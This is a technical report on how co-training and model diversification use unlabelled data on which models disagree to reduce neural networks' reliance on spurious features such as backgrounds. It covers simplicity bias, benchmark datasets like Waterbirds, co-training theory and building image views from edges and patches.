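# Co-training and view disagreement as ways to reduce neural networks' reliance on spurious features

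## Spurious features and what unlabelled data can reveal

A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a property of the input that predicts the label in a model's training data but not in deployment. Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels, and every training photograph shows cows on grass or camels on sand. A neural network can fit these labels by recognising the animal or by recognising the ground. Both rules label every training photograph correctly, but given a cow in a desert, the first predicts "cow" and the second "camel". Co-training and diversification are two families of methods that aim to expose and correct such shortcuts. Both train two or more models and use unlabelled examples on which the models disagree.

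*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a milder version of the example, in which most cows stand on pasture. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses the strict version above. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to keep holding as it did in the past. Under this definition, whether a correlation is spurious depends on what people want the classifier for, and can't be determined from the pixels. A classifier that sorts landscape photographs by terrain, for example, should use the grass and ignore the cow.

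The problem also occurs in real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran pictures of cows through a commercial tagging service. A cow on an alpine pasture got the tag "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a picture of cows on a beach, the top five tags described the water and shore and included no animal. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the reverse case, an empty green hillside that a network may label as a herd of grazing sheep.

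Beery and colleagues also measured the effect, using images from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at the ten locations it had trained on and 41.04% wrong at nine new ones, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the error at new locations was still more than twice as high. The crops keep a little background, but scenery is probably not the only cause of the gap, since lighting and camera type also vary between locations.

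### Why training tends to settle on the grass

The spurious ratio is the share of examples in a dataset on which the shortcut's prediction matches the true label. If 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand, the ratio is 0.9, and the background rule gets one labelled photograph in ten wrong. Training can reduce these errors by relying more on the animal. Arjovsky and colleagues also use differences between datasets. If 80% of cows are on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the link between grass and cows is unstable. Neither the errors nor the differences are present when the ratio is 1 in all the labelled data. This is called complete correlation, and it means the shortcut alone fits the labelled data perfectly.

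A network in that position often learns only the simpler feature instead of combining both. This is called simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs in order to classify as well as that feature allows. They built artificial data in which one coordinate separates the two classes with a single cut. Each of the other coordinates also separates them perfectly, but takes four cuts because the classes alternate across five bands.

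To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled some of them across examples, which removed those coordinates' information about the label. Shuffling all the banded coordinates did not change the network's accuracy, while shuffling the easy one reduced it to chance, even when there were 249 banded coordinates and only one easy one. The networks were able to learn the bands, since the same training reached 100% accuracy once the easy coordinate was removed. In another dataset, the easy coordinate was noisy and could support only 95% accuracy, while the banded ones still supported 100%. The networks still relied on the easy coordinate and scored about 95%.

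Shah and colleagues found the same with images. Each image in their MNIST-CIFAR dataset stacks a handwritten digit and a small photograph of a vehicle, and a zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard architectures all learned to rely on the digit alone, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reaches 95.4% accuracy when it can use only the vehicle. Ensembles of independently trained networks did not solve the problem on these datasets, because each member relied on the easy feature. The methods in the rest of the report therefore have to make models differ, by restricting what they can use or by penalising them for predicting alike.

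*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) links the extreme form of simplicity bias to complete correlation: when the simple features are enough to classify the training set perfectly, the network in effect ignores the others.

It is less certain how far these results carry over to real images, such as cows on grass. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because features are easier to define there. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that real shortcuts are the simple features. This is plausible for a patch of green compared with the outline of an animal, but nobody has counted how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs for each.

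### Why held-out photographs do not help

The usual check on a trained model is its accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that training did not use. That check cannot separate the animal classifier from the background classifier, and the reason is short enough to give in full. Lee and colleagues write the set of acceptable classifiers as

F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }

where F is the set of functions the model could learn, L(f) is the expected loss of f on the source of the labelled data, and ε is small. Take L to be the error rate. Two classifiers can give different answers on a photograph only if at least one of them is wrong, so any two members of the set disagree on at most a share 2ε of the source photographs. If both are 99% accurate, they differ on at most 2%. Under complete correlation both of the cow-and-camel classifiers have zero error, and they agree on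 every photograph that the source will ever produce. A larger held-out set does not change this.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many predictors that perform similarly on held-out data. They retrained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Held-out accuracy stayed the same, but results varied on stress tests, which each probe one behaviour. Changing the seed alone could change which shortcut a model learned, so simplicity bias is better seen as a strong tendency than as a law.

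D'Amour and colleagues separate this from a second kind of failure, in which the shortcut improves held-out accuracy. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that is not in the image, so the most accurate classifier on that data has to use them. The distinction matters for the methods below, especially diversification, because Lee and colleagues assume that the classifier they want is already among those that fit the labelled data almost perfectly. This holds for cows and camels, where the animal alone is enough to predict the label. It may fail for the skin-cancer data, where a classifier that ignores the ink marks would have lower held-out accuracy than one that uses them.

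### What a cow in the desert adds

On an unlabelled photograph of a cow in a desert, the animal classifier outputs "cow" and the background classifier outputs "camel", which is the first evidence that they are different classifiers. Lee and colleagues formalise this by treating two functions as the same if they agree on every unlabelled example. With n unlabelled photographs and two possible labels, there are at most 2ⁿ distinguishable classifiers, however many functions the network could represent. The animal and background classifiers would count as the same function if the unlabelled set held only cows on grass and camels on sand, but they count as different once it includes the cow in the desert.

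The disagreement does not show which feature is the right one. Suppose someone had collected the same photographs to classify terrain, with one label for grass and the other for sand. The labelled and unlabelled images would be the same, and so would the disagreement, but the correct answer for the desert cow would be the opposite. No procedure that uses only these photographs and has no built-in preference between the features can be right in both cases.

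The missing information has to come from elsewhere, either from a model that cannot easily use the shortcut or from a few extra labels. A network that receives only the edges in each photograph receives little of the colour that separates grass from sand, so its prediction on the desert cow depends more on the animal's outline. This works only if the model's designer has guessed roughly what the shortcut is. With extra labels, a person can label the desert cow, which rules out the background classifier.

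Unlabelled data can also increase a network's reliance on spurious features. In self-training, a model assigns labels to unlabelled examples and then trains on these pseudo-labels, in the hope that they are right more often than chance. It usually starts with the pseudo-labels to which it gives the highest probability, then repeats the process on more of the data. But a classifier that relies on the background will label a cow in the desert "camel", possibly with high confidence, and training on that pseudo-label weakens any use the network was making of the cow's shape.

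Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, tried self-training on photographs of faces in which hair colour was correlated with the gender label. The unlabelled faces did not have this correlation. Self-training lowered the accuracy of a network restricted to small patches of the image from 69.4% to 64.9%, but raised that of an ordinary network from 67.1% to 71.6%, so self-training on its own is unreliable here. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets with realistic shifts between training and use. Many methods that used the extra data, including self-training, did no better than ordinary training on the labelled data alone.

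### Two ways to use the disagreement

Co-training pushes two models towards agreement by training them on different views and having each learn from the other's pseudo-labels. A view is one of several descriptions of the same example. Suppose one model uses edges and the other uses small patches of colour and texture. If the edge model gives the desert cow the pseudo-label "cow", the patch model has to fit a photograph in which sand goes with "cow", so the background no longer reliably predicts the label. Jain and colleagues applied this idea to shortcuts in images. It depends on at least one model making little use of the shortcut, because two models that both rely on the background will agree on the wrong label.

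Diversification trains several models to disagree and then selects one. All of them must fit the labelled photographs, but training penalises them for making matching predictions on the unlabelled ones. With luck, one model learns to classify the animal and another the background. In the method of Lee and colleagues, a person then labels a handful of the photographs on which the models differ most, and the model with the most correct answers is selected. Nobody has to know the shortcut in advance, but someone must supply extra information to choose between the models. The models may also differ over something irrelevant instead of the background.

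### Worst-group accuracy and the test datasets

Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. Suppose 5% of the test photographs show an animal on the wrong ground. A classifier that uses only the background still scores 95%. Worst-group accuracy reveals the problem because it is the model's lowest accuracy on any group, where each group is one combination of label and spurious attribute. This example has four groups, and the background classifier scores 0% on two of them, cows on sand and camels on grass, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

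In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study this. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. An ordinary network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst group, even though it had fitted every training image, including those 56. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) shows a typical error, in which a classifier mistook a landbird in front of water for a waterbird.

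*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still uses worst-group accuracy as a main measure, but it reports that three species in the Waterbirds dataset are labelled "waterbird" when they should be labelled "landbird". Small differences between methods on this dataset therefore deserve some suspicion.

The table lists the datasets that matter most for comparing the two families. Its Waterbirds entry is a variant in which Lee and colleagues deleted the exceptions from the labelled data, raising the spurious ratio from 0.95 to 1.

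| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Spurious ratio in the labelled data | Unlabelled data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tinted STL-10 | One of ten object classes | A colour tint specific to each class | 1 | 3,500 photographs without the tint |
| CelebA, as in Jain and colleagues | Gender | Blond or non-blond hair | 1 | 4,000 faces, 1,000 for each combination of gender and hair colour |
| Waterbirds, complete correlation | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 1 | The original validation images, with each kind of bird split equally between backgrounds |
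| MNIST-CIFAR | Car or truck | Digit zero or one | 1 | Images with no link between digit and vehicle |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or normal tissue | No single known one; hospitals differ | Not defined | 600,030 image patches from a hospital outside the training data |

Camelyon17 is unlike the other datasets and is the closest to practice. Each input is a small patch from a lymph-node slide, and the label records whether the patch's centre contains tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives the split as 302,436 training patches from three hospitals and 85,054 test patches from another. Since nobody has named the shortcut, researchers can't score accuracy by group, so they report overall accuracy at the new hospital.

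The name CelebA covers several different tasks. Jain and colleagues predict gender, with hair colour as the shortcut, and report ordinary accuracy on a test set where predicting from hair colour alone would score 50.18%. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues predict hair colour, with gender as the shortcut. Lee and colleagues made four more versions from other pairs of attributes, such as an open mouth and lipstick. CelebA scores from these papers are therefore not comparable with one another.

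Newer benchmarks vary the background more widely. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tests how much CLIP, a model that matches images with text, relies on the background. The paper places 33 kinds of object, from African elephants to park benches, against water, snow, forest, desert and indoor scenes.

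## How independent the two views must be

Co-training began as a way to train classifiers with fewer labels. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) trained two classifiers on two views of the same web pages and had each label pages for the other. They also proved a theorem giving conditions under which a model can learn the right rule from labels that another model often gets wrong, so their result is relevant to shortcuts.

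### The web-page experiment

The task was to find course home pages among 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four universities. The words on a page and the words in links to it from other pages are two natural views of that page. For example, the word "handouts" on a page suggests a course, and a link that reads "my advisor" suggests that it leads to a faculty member's page.

Blum and Mitchell set aside 263 pages for testing and used the labels of only 12 of the others, three course pages and nine pages of other kinds. The algorithm then ran as follows:

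1. Draw 75 unlabelled pages at random to form a pool.
2. Train one classifier on the page words and another on the link words, using every page that has a label or pseudo-label.
3. Let each classifier choose four pages from the pool: the one it most confidently labels as a course page, and the three it most confidently labels as something else.
4. Add the chosen pages to the training set with those pseudo-labels, refill the pool with eight random pages, and return to step 2.

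After 30 rounds, the training set contained up to 240 pseudo-labelled pages in addition to the 12 labelled ones. The one-to-three ratio of course pages to other pages roughly matches the data, in which 22% of pages are course pages. Choosing from all the unlabelled pages instead of a small pool gave worse results, presumably because the most confident choices were then less typical of the data.

Both classifiers used naive Bayes, which treats the words as independent of one another once the label is known. A third classifier combined the two by multiplying their probabilities. The table gives the average test error over five random splits of the data.

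| Classifier | Error with 12 labels only | Error after co-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page words | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Link words | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

A classifier that always predicts "not a course page" has an error of 22%. The link classifier gained little, and Blum and Mitchell suggest that links may contain too few words to support an accurate rule. The experiment covered one task on one dataset, and the labelled and unlabelled pages came from the same source, so it can't show whether co-training removes a shortcut.

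### Sufficiency and compatibility

The first assumption behind the theorem is that each view is enough to determine the label, so some classifier f₁ on the first view and some classifier f₂ on the second both label every possible example correctly. These two classifiers therefore always agree. Blum and Mitchell call any pair that always agrees compatible with the data. Compatibility can be tested with unlabelled examples, because a pair that disagrees on even one of them can't be the true pair.

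They picture this as a graph. Each distinct page text is a dot on the left, each distinct set of link words is a dot on the right, and each web page is a line joining its text to its links. A compatible pair gives both ends of a line the same label, so all dots connected by a chain of lines share a label. One labelled page therefore determines the label of its whole connected piece. If the graph has k pieces, on the order of k/ε labels are enough to bring the error down to ε. Extra unlabelled pages help by adding lines that merge pieces.

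If the second view is an exact copy of the first, the unlabelled data can't rule out any classifier, even if both views are sufficient. Each dot connects only to its own copy, so every pair of identical classifiers is compatible.

The second assumption, conditional independence, is that once the true label is known, one view gives no further information about the other. Web pages probably violate this assumption, even though the person who writes a page is usually not the person who links to it. For example, a page about a graphics course is likely to mention graphics, and so are many of the links to it, so the two views share information beyond the label "course page".

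Blum and Mitchell also doubted conditional independence, remarking that their theorem can be read as a reason to think the assumption implausible. If it held, any course-page text could occur with any course-page links, so all the course pages would form one connected piece and all the other pages a second. Only four pairs of classifiers would then be compatible with the unlabelled data: the true pair, its exact reverse, and the two that give every page the same label. Unlabelled data would therefore settle almost the whole problem, and a slight hint would be enough to choose between the true pair and its reverse.

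### Why one view's mistakes can act as random noise

The theorem assumes a predictor h that uses only the first view and is slightly better than chance, and a learning method for the second view that can find the true rule even when some of the labels have been flipped at random. If the two views are conditionally independent, h and unlabelled examples are enough to learn the true rule in the second view to any desired accuracy.

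We can prove this with the example of cows and camels. Let p be the share of photographs that show cows, let c be the share that h labels "cow", and let q be the share of the photographs labeled "cow" that do show cows. "Better than chance" means that c isn't negligible and that q exceeds p by more than a negligible amount.

First, work out how often h mislabels each animal. A share qc of all photographs are cows that h labels "cow". Cows make up a share p, so h gets qc/p of them right and mislabels the rest. In the same way, a share (1−q)c of all photographs are camels that h labels "cow", and camels make up 1−p. The two error rates are

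cows labelled "camel": 1 − qc/p

camels labelled "cow": (1−q)c/(1−p)

Which cows h gets wrong depends only on the first view, and conditional independence means that, among cows, the first view is independent of the second. To a learner that sees only the second view, the cows' labels therefore look as if each had been flipped at random with the same fixed probability. The same holds for camels, with a different probability.

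Adding the two rates gives

1 − c(q−p) / (p(1−p))

which is below 1 whenever h is better than chance. The last step shows that a sum below 1 is all the learner needs, even if one of the rates is above one half. Suppose h mislabels 10% of cows and 60% of camels. It hands out the label "cow" too freely, so change each "cow" label to "camel" with probability 1/3. Both error rates become 40%, and a method that copes with equal noise below 50% can take over. In general, if the rates are α for cows and a larger β for camels, the right flipping probability is (β−α)/(1+β−α), and the common rate β/(1+β−α) is below one half exactly when α+β is below 1. A learner that doesn't know the rates can try different numbers of flips and compare the resulting classifiers on separate data.

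The problem itself requires the limit of 1. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) point out that without such a limit, every explanation of the noisy labels has a counterpart that swaps the two classes and fits the data equally well. For example, noise of 30% on both animals produces the same data as noise of 70% on both with the names "cow" and "camel" exchanged. They also extend the co-training result to cases where the input doesn't fully determine the label, such as a photograph too blurred to show which animal is in it.

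### A background model as the teacher

Let h be a model that uses only the background. Half the unlabelled photographs show cows. The model labels half of all the photographs "cow", and 70% of those labels are correct. Then p = c = 0.5 and q = 0.7, so the noise rates are 1 − 0.7 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.3 for cows and 0.3 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.3 for camels, which sum to 0.6.

Train a second model, the student, on these pseudo-labels and show it only the animal's outline. Assume that among cows the outline has no connection with the ground, and likewise among camels. If the student's true error is e, it disagrees with the pseudo-labels on a share

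0.3 × (1−e) + 0.7 × e = 0.3 + 0.4e

of the photographs. This is smallest when e is zero. The student fits its labels best by learning the true rule, although 30% of those labels are wrong, because nothing in an outline shows which labels are the wrong ones.

If the student also sees the background, training favors copying the teacher's rule, which reduces the student's disagreement with the pseudo-labels to zero but leaves its true error at 30%. The pseudo-labels are the same in both cases, and only the presence of the shortcut in the student's view differs.

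More generally, let r be the spurious ratio in the unlabelled data. With balanced classes, an outline-only student disagrees with the background model on a fraction (1−r) + (2r−1)e of examples. The table gives this fraction for four values of r. Its third column uses a standard bound in which the number of examples needed grows with 1/(1−2η)², where η is the noise rate. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) builds on the same bound.

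| Spurious ratio in the unlabelled data | Sum of the two noise rates | Examples needed, relative to clean labels | Rule that best fits the pseudo-labels, if the student sees only outlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | About 1.6 times | The true one |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 6.25 times | The true one |
| 0.5 | 1 | No number is enough | All rules fit equally well |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | Not covered by the bound | The true one with "cow" and "camel" swapped |

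The row for 0.5 describes the unlabelled data in Jain and colleagues' CelebA task and in Lee and colleagues' version of Waterbirds. A shortcut model provides no useful training signal on these data, so any correction has to come from the other view.

Suppose the outline model labels 90% of the unlabelled photographs correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to the background or the animal's coat. A student that sees patches of colour and texture then trains on pseudo-labels with noise rates of about 0.1. It can fit most of these labels by using the coat, but not by using the background. A student that sees only the background will stay at chance.

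The proof assumes that the student's view is sufficient to predict the label, but doesn't assume this of the teacher's view. That is useful here because the teacher's view, the background, is not sufficient once the unlabelled data include cows on sand.

### Conditions weaker than independence

Later theory replaced conditional independence with milder requirements. Steven Abney's condition, weak dependence, allows the views to be related as long as no combination becomes too rare. *Co-Training and Expansion*, by Balcan, Blum and Yang, states the condition for any set S₁ of cows defined by the first view and any set S₂ defined by the second. The probability of S₂ among the cows in S₁ must be at least some fixed fraction α of its probability among all cows, where α = 1 corresponds to independence.

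Weak dependence is still a demanding condition. Suppose the first model confidently labels a few cows, and the second model learns to recognise all but a share ε of them. Weak dependence then implies that the second model recognises all but at most ε/α of all cows. So one round of teaching is nearly enough, however few cows the first model labelled. The 1998 algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and neither independence nor weak dependence explains why it would need so many.

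Balcan and colleagues' own condition, expansion, does explain it. Let S₁ be the cows that the first model labels confidently and S₂ the cows that the second does. Expansion requires that, for every such pair of sets,

Pr(exactly one model is confident) ≥ ε × min[ Pr(both are confident), Pr(neither is confident) ]

where ε is some fixed positive number. The cows on the left are the ones on which one model can teach the other. If there are none, co-training stops, so something close to expansion is necessary as well as sufficient. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, and also depends on the target error and on how many cows the models could label at the start.

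Balcan and colleagues give an example with clusters, which can be adapted to cows. Suppose that cows' outlines fall into many poses and their coats into many patterns, and that each pose occurs with only three patterns. This violates even weak dependence, because most combinations never occur. But one labelled cow lets the outline model label every cow in the same pose. Those photographs give the coat model labels for three patterns, which lead to further poses, and so on until every cow is labelled. This works if the links between poses and patterns form a well-connected graph. If highland cattle shared no pose and no pattern with dairy cattle, a label for one would never reach the other.

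Balcan and colleagues assume less about the data but much more about the models, which must never be confident and wrong. A background model breaks this rule whenever it confidently labels a desert cow "camel". In a rough analysis that allows for some errors, they predict that the number of confidently labelled cows grows exponentially at first while the pseudo-labels lose accuracy only slowly. Once the models have labelled most of the cows, accuracy can fall quickly, which is a reason not to run co-training for too many rounds.

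Wang and Zhou start from how much the models disagree, wherever the disagreement comes from. It can come from two views, or from two learning algorithms that see the same input. Their bound on the student's error improves after the first round if

disagreement > teacher's error + half the student's initial error

where the disagreement is between the original teacher and the retrained student. The idea is that the teacher's error accounts for some of the disagreement, and the rest reflects things the teacher gets right and the student gets wrong. Retraining tends to bring the student closer to the teacher, so the initial disagreement has to be at least this large.

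The condition depends on which model is the teacher, which suits shortcuts well. Suppose the outline model is wrong on 10% of the unlabelled photographs and the background model on 45%, with independent errors. They disagree on 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 46% of photographs. With the outline model as teacher, the threshold is 10% + 22.5% = 32.5%, so the condition is met and the background model can improve. With the background model as teacher, the threshold is 45% + 5% = 50%, so the condition is not met. The outline model might still improve, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, the result agrees with the noise calculation that good labels come mainly from the outline model.

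In practice nobody knows these error rates in advance. Unlabelled data can show how often the two models disagree, but not how much of that disagreement comes from the teacher's errors. Wang and Zhou also show that the models' errors and their disagreement level off after enough rounds. As the disagreement approaches zero, co-training turns into self-training, and further rounds can make the models worse.

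They also analyse views that aren't sufficient on their own. They define a view's insufficiency as twice the error of the best possible classifier on that view, so it runs from 0 for a perfect view to 1 for a useless one. When every unlabelled example gets a confident label from at least one view, they bound the final error by roughly half the sum of the two views' best errors and the disagreement between their best classifiers. For a perfect outline view and a background view at a ratio of 0.5, these values are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the bound is 50%, no better than guessing. They meant the bound for views that each carry some information, and it doesn't take into account that the outline view is good enough alone.

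### A version of expansion that people can measure

More recent theory comes from work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's pseudo-labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. This is co-training in one direction, with a fixed teacher. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives error bounds for this setting that include the 1998 result as a special case.

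One argument relies on neighbours, which are examples that a good student should give the same label. Within a class, the teacher labels some photographs correctly and others wrongly. If the wrongly labelled photographs have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and the student mostly gives neighbours the same label, then it can't repeat the teacher's mistakes without also mislabelling many photographs that the teacher got right. Fitting the pseudo-labels well therefore pushes the student towards the correct labels.

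They define "enough" using (c, q)-expansion. Sets A and B satisfy this condition if, for every subset containing more than a fraction q of B, the fraction of A made up of the subset's neighbours is more than c times the subset's fraction of B. A larger c gives a tighter bound. The condition only has to hold for subsets that the student's right and wrong answers could produce, so it requires much less than Balcan and colleagues' general version.

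For co-training, let two photographs be neighbours when they have the same second view. The neighbours of a desert cow are then all the photographs with the same outline, whatever the ground. A student that sees only outlines gives them all the same label automatically. Under conditional independence c is 1 and q is 0, and the bound for a class becomes

true error ≤ (disagreement with the pseudo-labels − α) / (1 − 2α)

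where α is the teacher's error on that class. This is the calculation from the previous example, rearranged. With α = 0.3, a student that disagrees with 34% of its pseudo-labels has a true error of at most 0.04/0.4 = 10%. The formula also shows what copying looks like. A student that disagrees with fewer than 30% of the labels would get a negative error, which is impossible, so it must be using something in its input that is related to the teacher's mistakes.

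In an example from Lang and colleagues, a teacher labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that sees the same words can rely on those two alone and reproduce every label, including the wrong ones.

In their experiment, the student was instead a simple classifier on top of sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning from a pretrained model. On negative reviews, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% over five runs, close to the bound of 5%. On positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35% in its worst run, with a bound of 37%. The measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, so more expansion went with more correction in this small test.

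These measurements are possible because Lang and colleagues prove that expansion in a large enough sample reliably indicates expansion in the whole population. Finding the subset that expands least is computationally intractable, so they approximated it by retraining the student on many samples and taking the lowest value they saw. They also took a shortcut to find neighbours, using language models to paraphrase reviews.

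The same check would be awkward to apply to cows and camels. It needs true labels, to separate the teacher's correct pseudo-labels from its wrong ones, and pairs of photographs showing the same animal on different ground. Someone who can assemble those pairs has probably already identified the shortcut.

### When the unlabelled data have a different mix

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) extend this theory to data in which minority examples, such as cows on sand, are rarer in one dataset than in another. They study linear regression on fixed, pretrained features. The teacher learns from labelled data with a minority share η_L, and the student learns from the teacher's pseudo-labels on unlabelled data with a minority share η_U.

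The student gains more when its features represent the groups differently from the teacher's features. This fits the earlier theory that a student inherits more of the teacher's errors when it represents the groups as the teacher does. The gain also tends to shrink as η_U moves away from η_L.

The simplest case has plentiful unlabelled data and a teacher and student that represent the groups in completely unrelated ways. If the test data have a minority share η_T, the parts of the error that come from group imbalance are proportional to

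teacher: (η_T − η_L)²

student: (η_U − η_L)²

with the same constant in both. Let the test data be balanced, so that η_T is 0.5. With η_L = 0.4 and η_U = 0.1, the teacher's part is 0.01 and the student's is 0.09. If the groups are far enough apart, this outweighs what the student gains elsewhere, and it ends up worse than its teacher however much unlabelled data it has. With η_L = 0 and η_U = 0.5, the mix that many shortcut experiments use, both parts are 0.25, so the student corrects none of this error.

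Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with pretrained image models on Waterbirds and three other datasets. When the teacher had learned from imbalanced data, the student's average gain was positive if the unlabelled data had the same imbalance, and it fell as those data became more balanced. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, adding minority examples to the unlabelled set helped.

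This result may not apply to co-training, even though co-training relies on minority photographs such as cows in the desert. The teacher here is the biased model, so extra minority photographs give it more chances to pass on wrong labels. In co-training, the hope is that the other model labels those photographs. The theory also differs from the case of complete correlation, because its group feature doesn't predict the label at all. Its teacher does badly on the minority because it learned from few minority examples, not because it learned a rule that works only for the majority.

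Their remedy is to retrain the student on the pseudo-labelled examples it is most confident about, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.14% relative. When the teacher is biased and the unlabelled data are balanced, the confidence filter removes a larger fraction of the minority examples than of the majority examples, which brings the mix closer to that of the teacher's training data. That suits a student with one biased teacher, but it discards the photographs on which a second, unbiased teacher would be most useful.

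### What shortcuts do to the assumptions

Most co-training theory assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, an assumption Wang and Zhou state explicitly. When the spurious feature is completely correlated with the label in the labelled data, this assumption must be false, because otherwise the unlabelled set would contain no cows in deserts for the models to disagree on.

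Accuracy on labelled data therefore no longer measures how noisy a model's pseudo-labels will be. The background model makes no errors on the labelled photographs but may be wrong on half the unlabelled ones. The theorem requires a predictor that is better than chance on the unlabelled data, and nobody can check this without more labels.

Labelled data may not reveal dependence between the views either. Suppose both views include the background. In the labelled photographs every cow stands on grass, so once we know that the animal is a cow, seeing grass in one view adds nothing to what we know about the other. In the unlabelled photographs cows stand on both grass and sand, so even if we know that the animal is a cow, we can still infer the background in one view from the other. Conditional independence can therefore hold in the labelled data but fail badly in the unlabelled data, where co-training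 uses it. The next section covers the evidence on how strongly the errors of real image models are correlated.

When the views are not independent, agreement between the models also stops being good evidence that they are right. In *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester proved a bound that justifies training the two models to agree. As Wang and Zhou summarise it, the disagreement between two co-trained classifiers is an upper bound on their error when the views are conditionally independent. Two classifiers that both rely on the background don't meet this condition. They agree on every photograph, but at a spurious ratio of 0.5 they are wrong on half of them.

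Suppose one view is the outline plus the background, and the other is the coat plus the background. Each view suffices, so the first assumption holds. But both views of a photograph include the same background, so each line in Blum and Mitchell's graph joins two views with grass or two with sand. The graph therefore has at least four separate pieces: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The labelled photographs determine the labels of the first and last pieces. If there are exactly four pieces, the other two can each take either label, which leaves four compatible pairs of classifiers. One is the true pair, and another uses only the background. In both pairs, the two classifiers fit all the labelled photographs and agree on every unlabelled one, so more unlabelled data of the same kind can't distinguish the pairs.

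Removing the background from one view can merge the graph's four pieces into two, one for each animal. If the first view is the outline alone, and the same outlines occur on both grass and sand, each outline connects that animal's coats on grass with its coats on sand. The existing labels are then enough to label both pieces. If the background has to stay in both views, the graph needs two more labels, one for a cow on sand and one for a camel on grass.

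## Building views that make different mistakes

A photograph is a single grid of pixels, without the two natural views that a web page has. Anyone who wants to co-train image models therefore has to build the views first, then check that models trained on them fail on different images.

### Edges and patches

One approach is to use a feature prior, which restricts a model's input or architecture so that the model relies on one kind of feature. Jain and colleagues used priors for shape and for texture.

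The shape views replace each photograph with its edges. The Canny method smooths the image, converts it to grey and marks each pixel as edge or not edge, which leaves something like a line drawing. The Sobel method blurs a grey image and records how sharply the brightness changes at each point, so some texture survives. The texture view keeps the original photograph but uses a different network, BagNet, which computes features from small patches, 10 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image, and pools them without using their positions. BagNet can respond to grass, fur or sand, but not to how an animal's head, legs and body fit together.

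They trained each kind of model on 100 labelled images per class from CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two datasets of small photographs in ten classes. To compare two models, they scored each test image 1 if a model classified it correctly and 0 if not, then correlated the two lists of scores. If the models have accuracies a and b, the correlation is

(share that both get right − ab) / √(a(1−a) b(1−b))

This is 0 if one model's successes are no guide to the other's, and 1 if the two succeed on exactly the same images.

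| Pair of models | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two standard networks, different random starts | 0.598 | 0.554 |
| Two Canny models, different random starts | 0.545 | 0.523 |
| Two BagNets, different random starts | 0.655 | 0.486 |
| Standard and BagNet | 0.380 | 0.357 |
| Canny and Sobel | 0.324 | 0.392 |
| Standard and Canny | 0.237 | 0.305 |
| Sobel and BagNet | 0.173 | 0.262 |
| Canny and BagNet | 0.143 | 0.212 |

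The formula also gives the share of images that exactly one model gets right, where that model could correct the other. On CIFAR-10, the Canny model got 45% of test images right and the BagNet got 42%. Their correlation was 0.143, so the share is about 42%. For two standard networks with accuracies of 53% and 52% and a correlation of 0.598, it is about 20%.

Conditional independence concerns images with the same label, but these figures pool ten classes, so a low correlation does not test it. If cats are harder than ships for both models, their scores will correlate even if their errors among cats are unrelated. Some of the 0.143 correlation may therefore be harmless.

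### Why a new random seed is not a new view

The easiest way to get two models is to train the same architecture twice from different random starting weights. Two standard networks trained this way differ on a fifth of the images. But both receive the same pixels and share the same bias towards simple features, which is why the ensembles that Shah and colleagues trained all relied on the simple feature.

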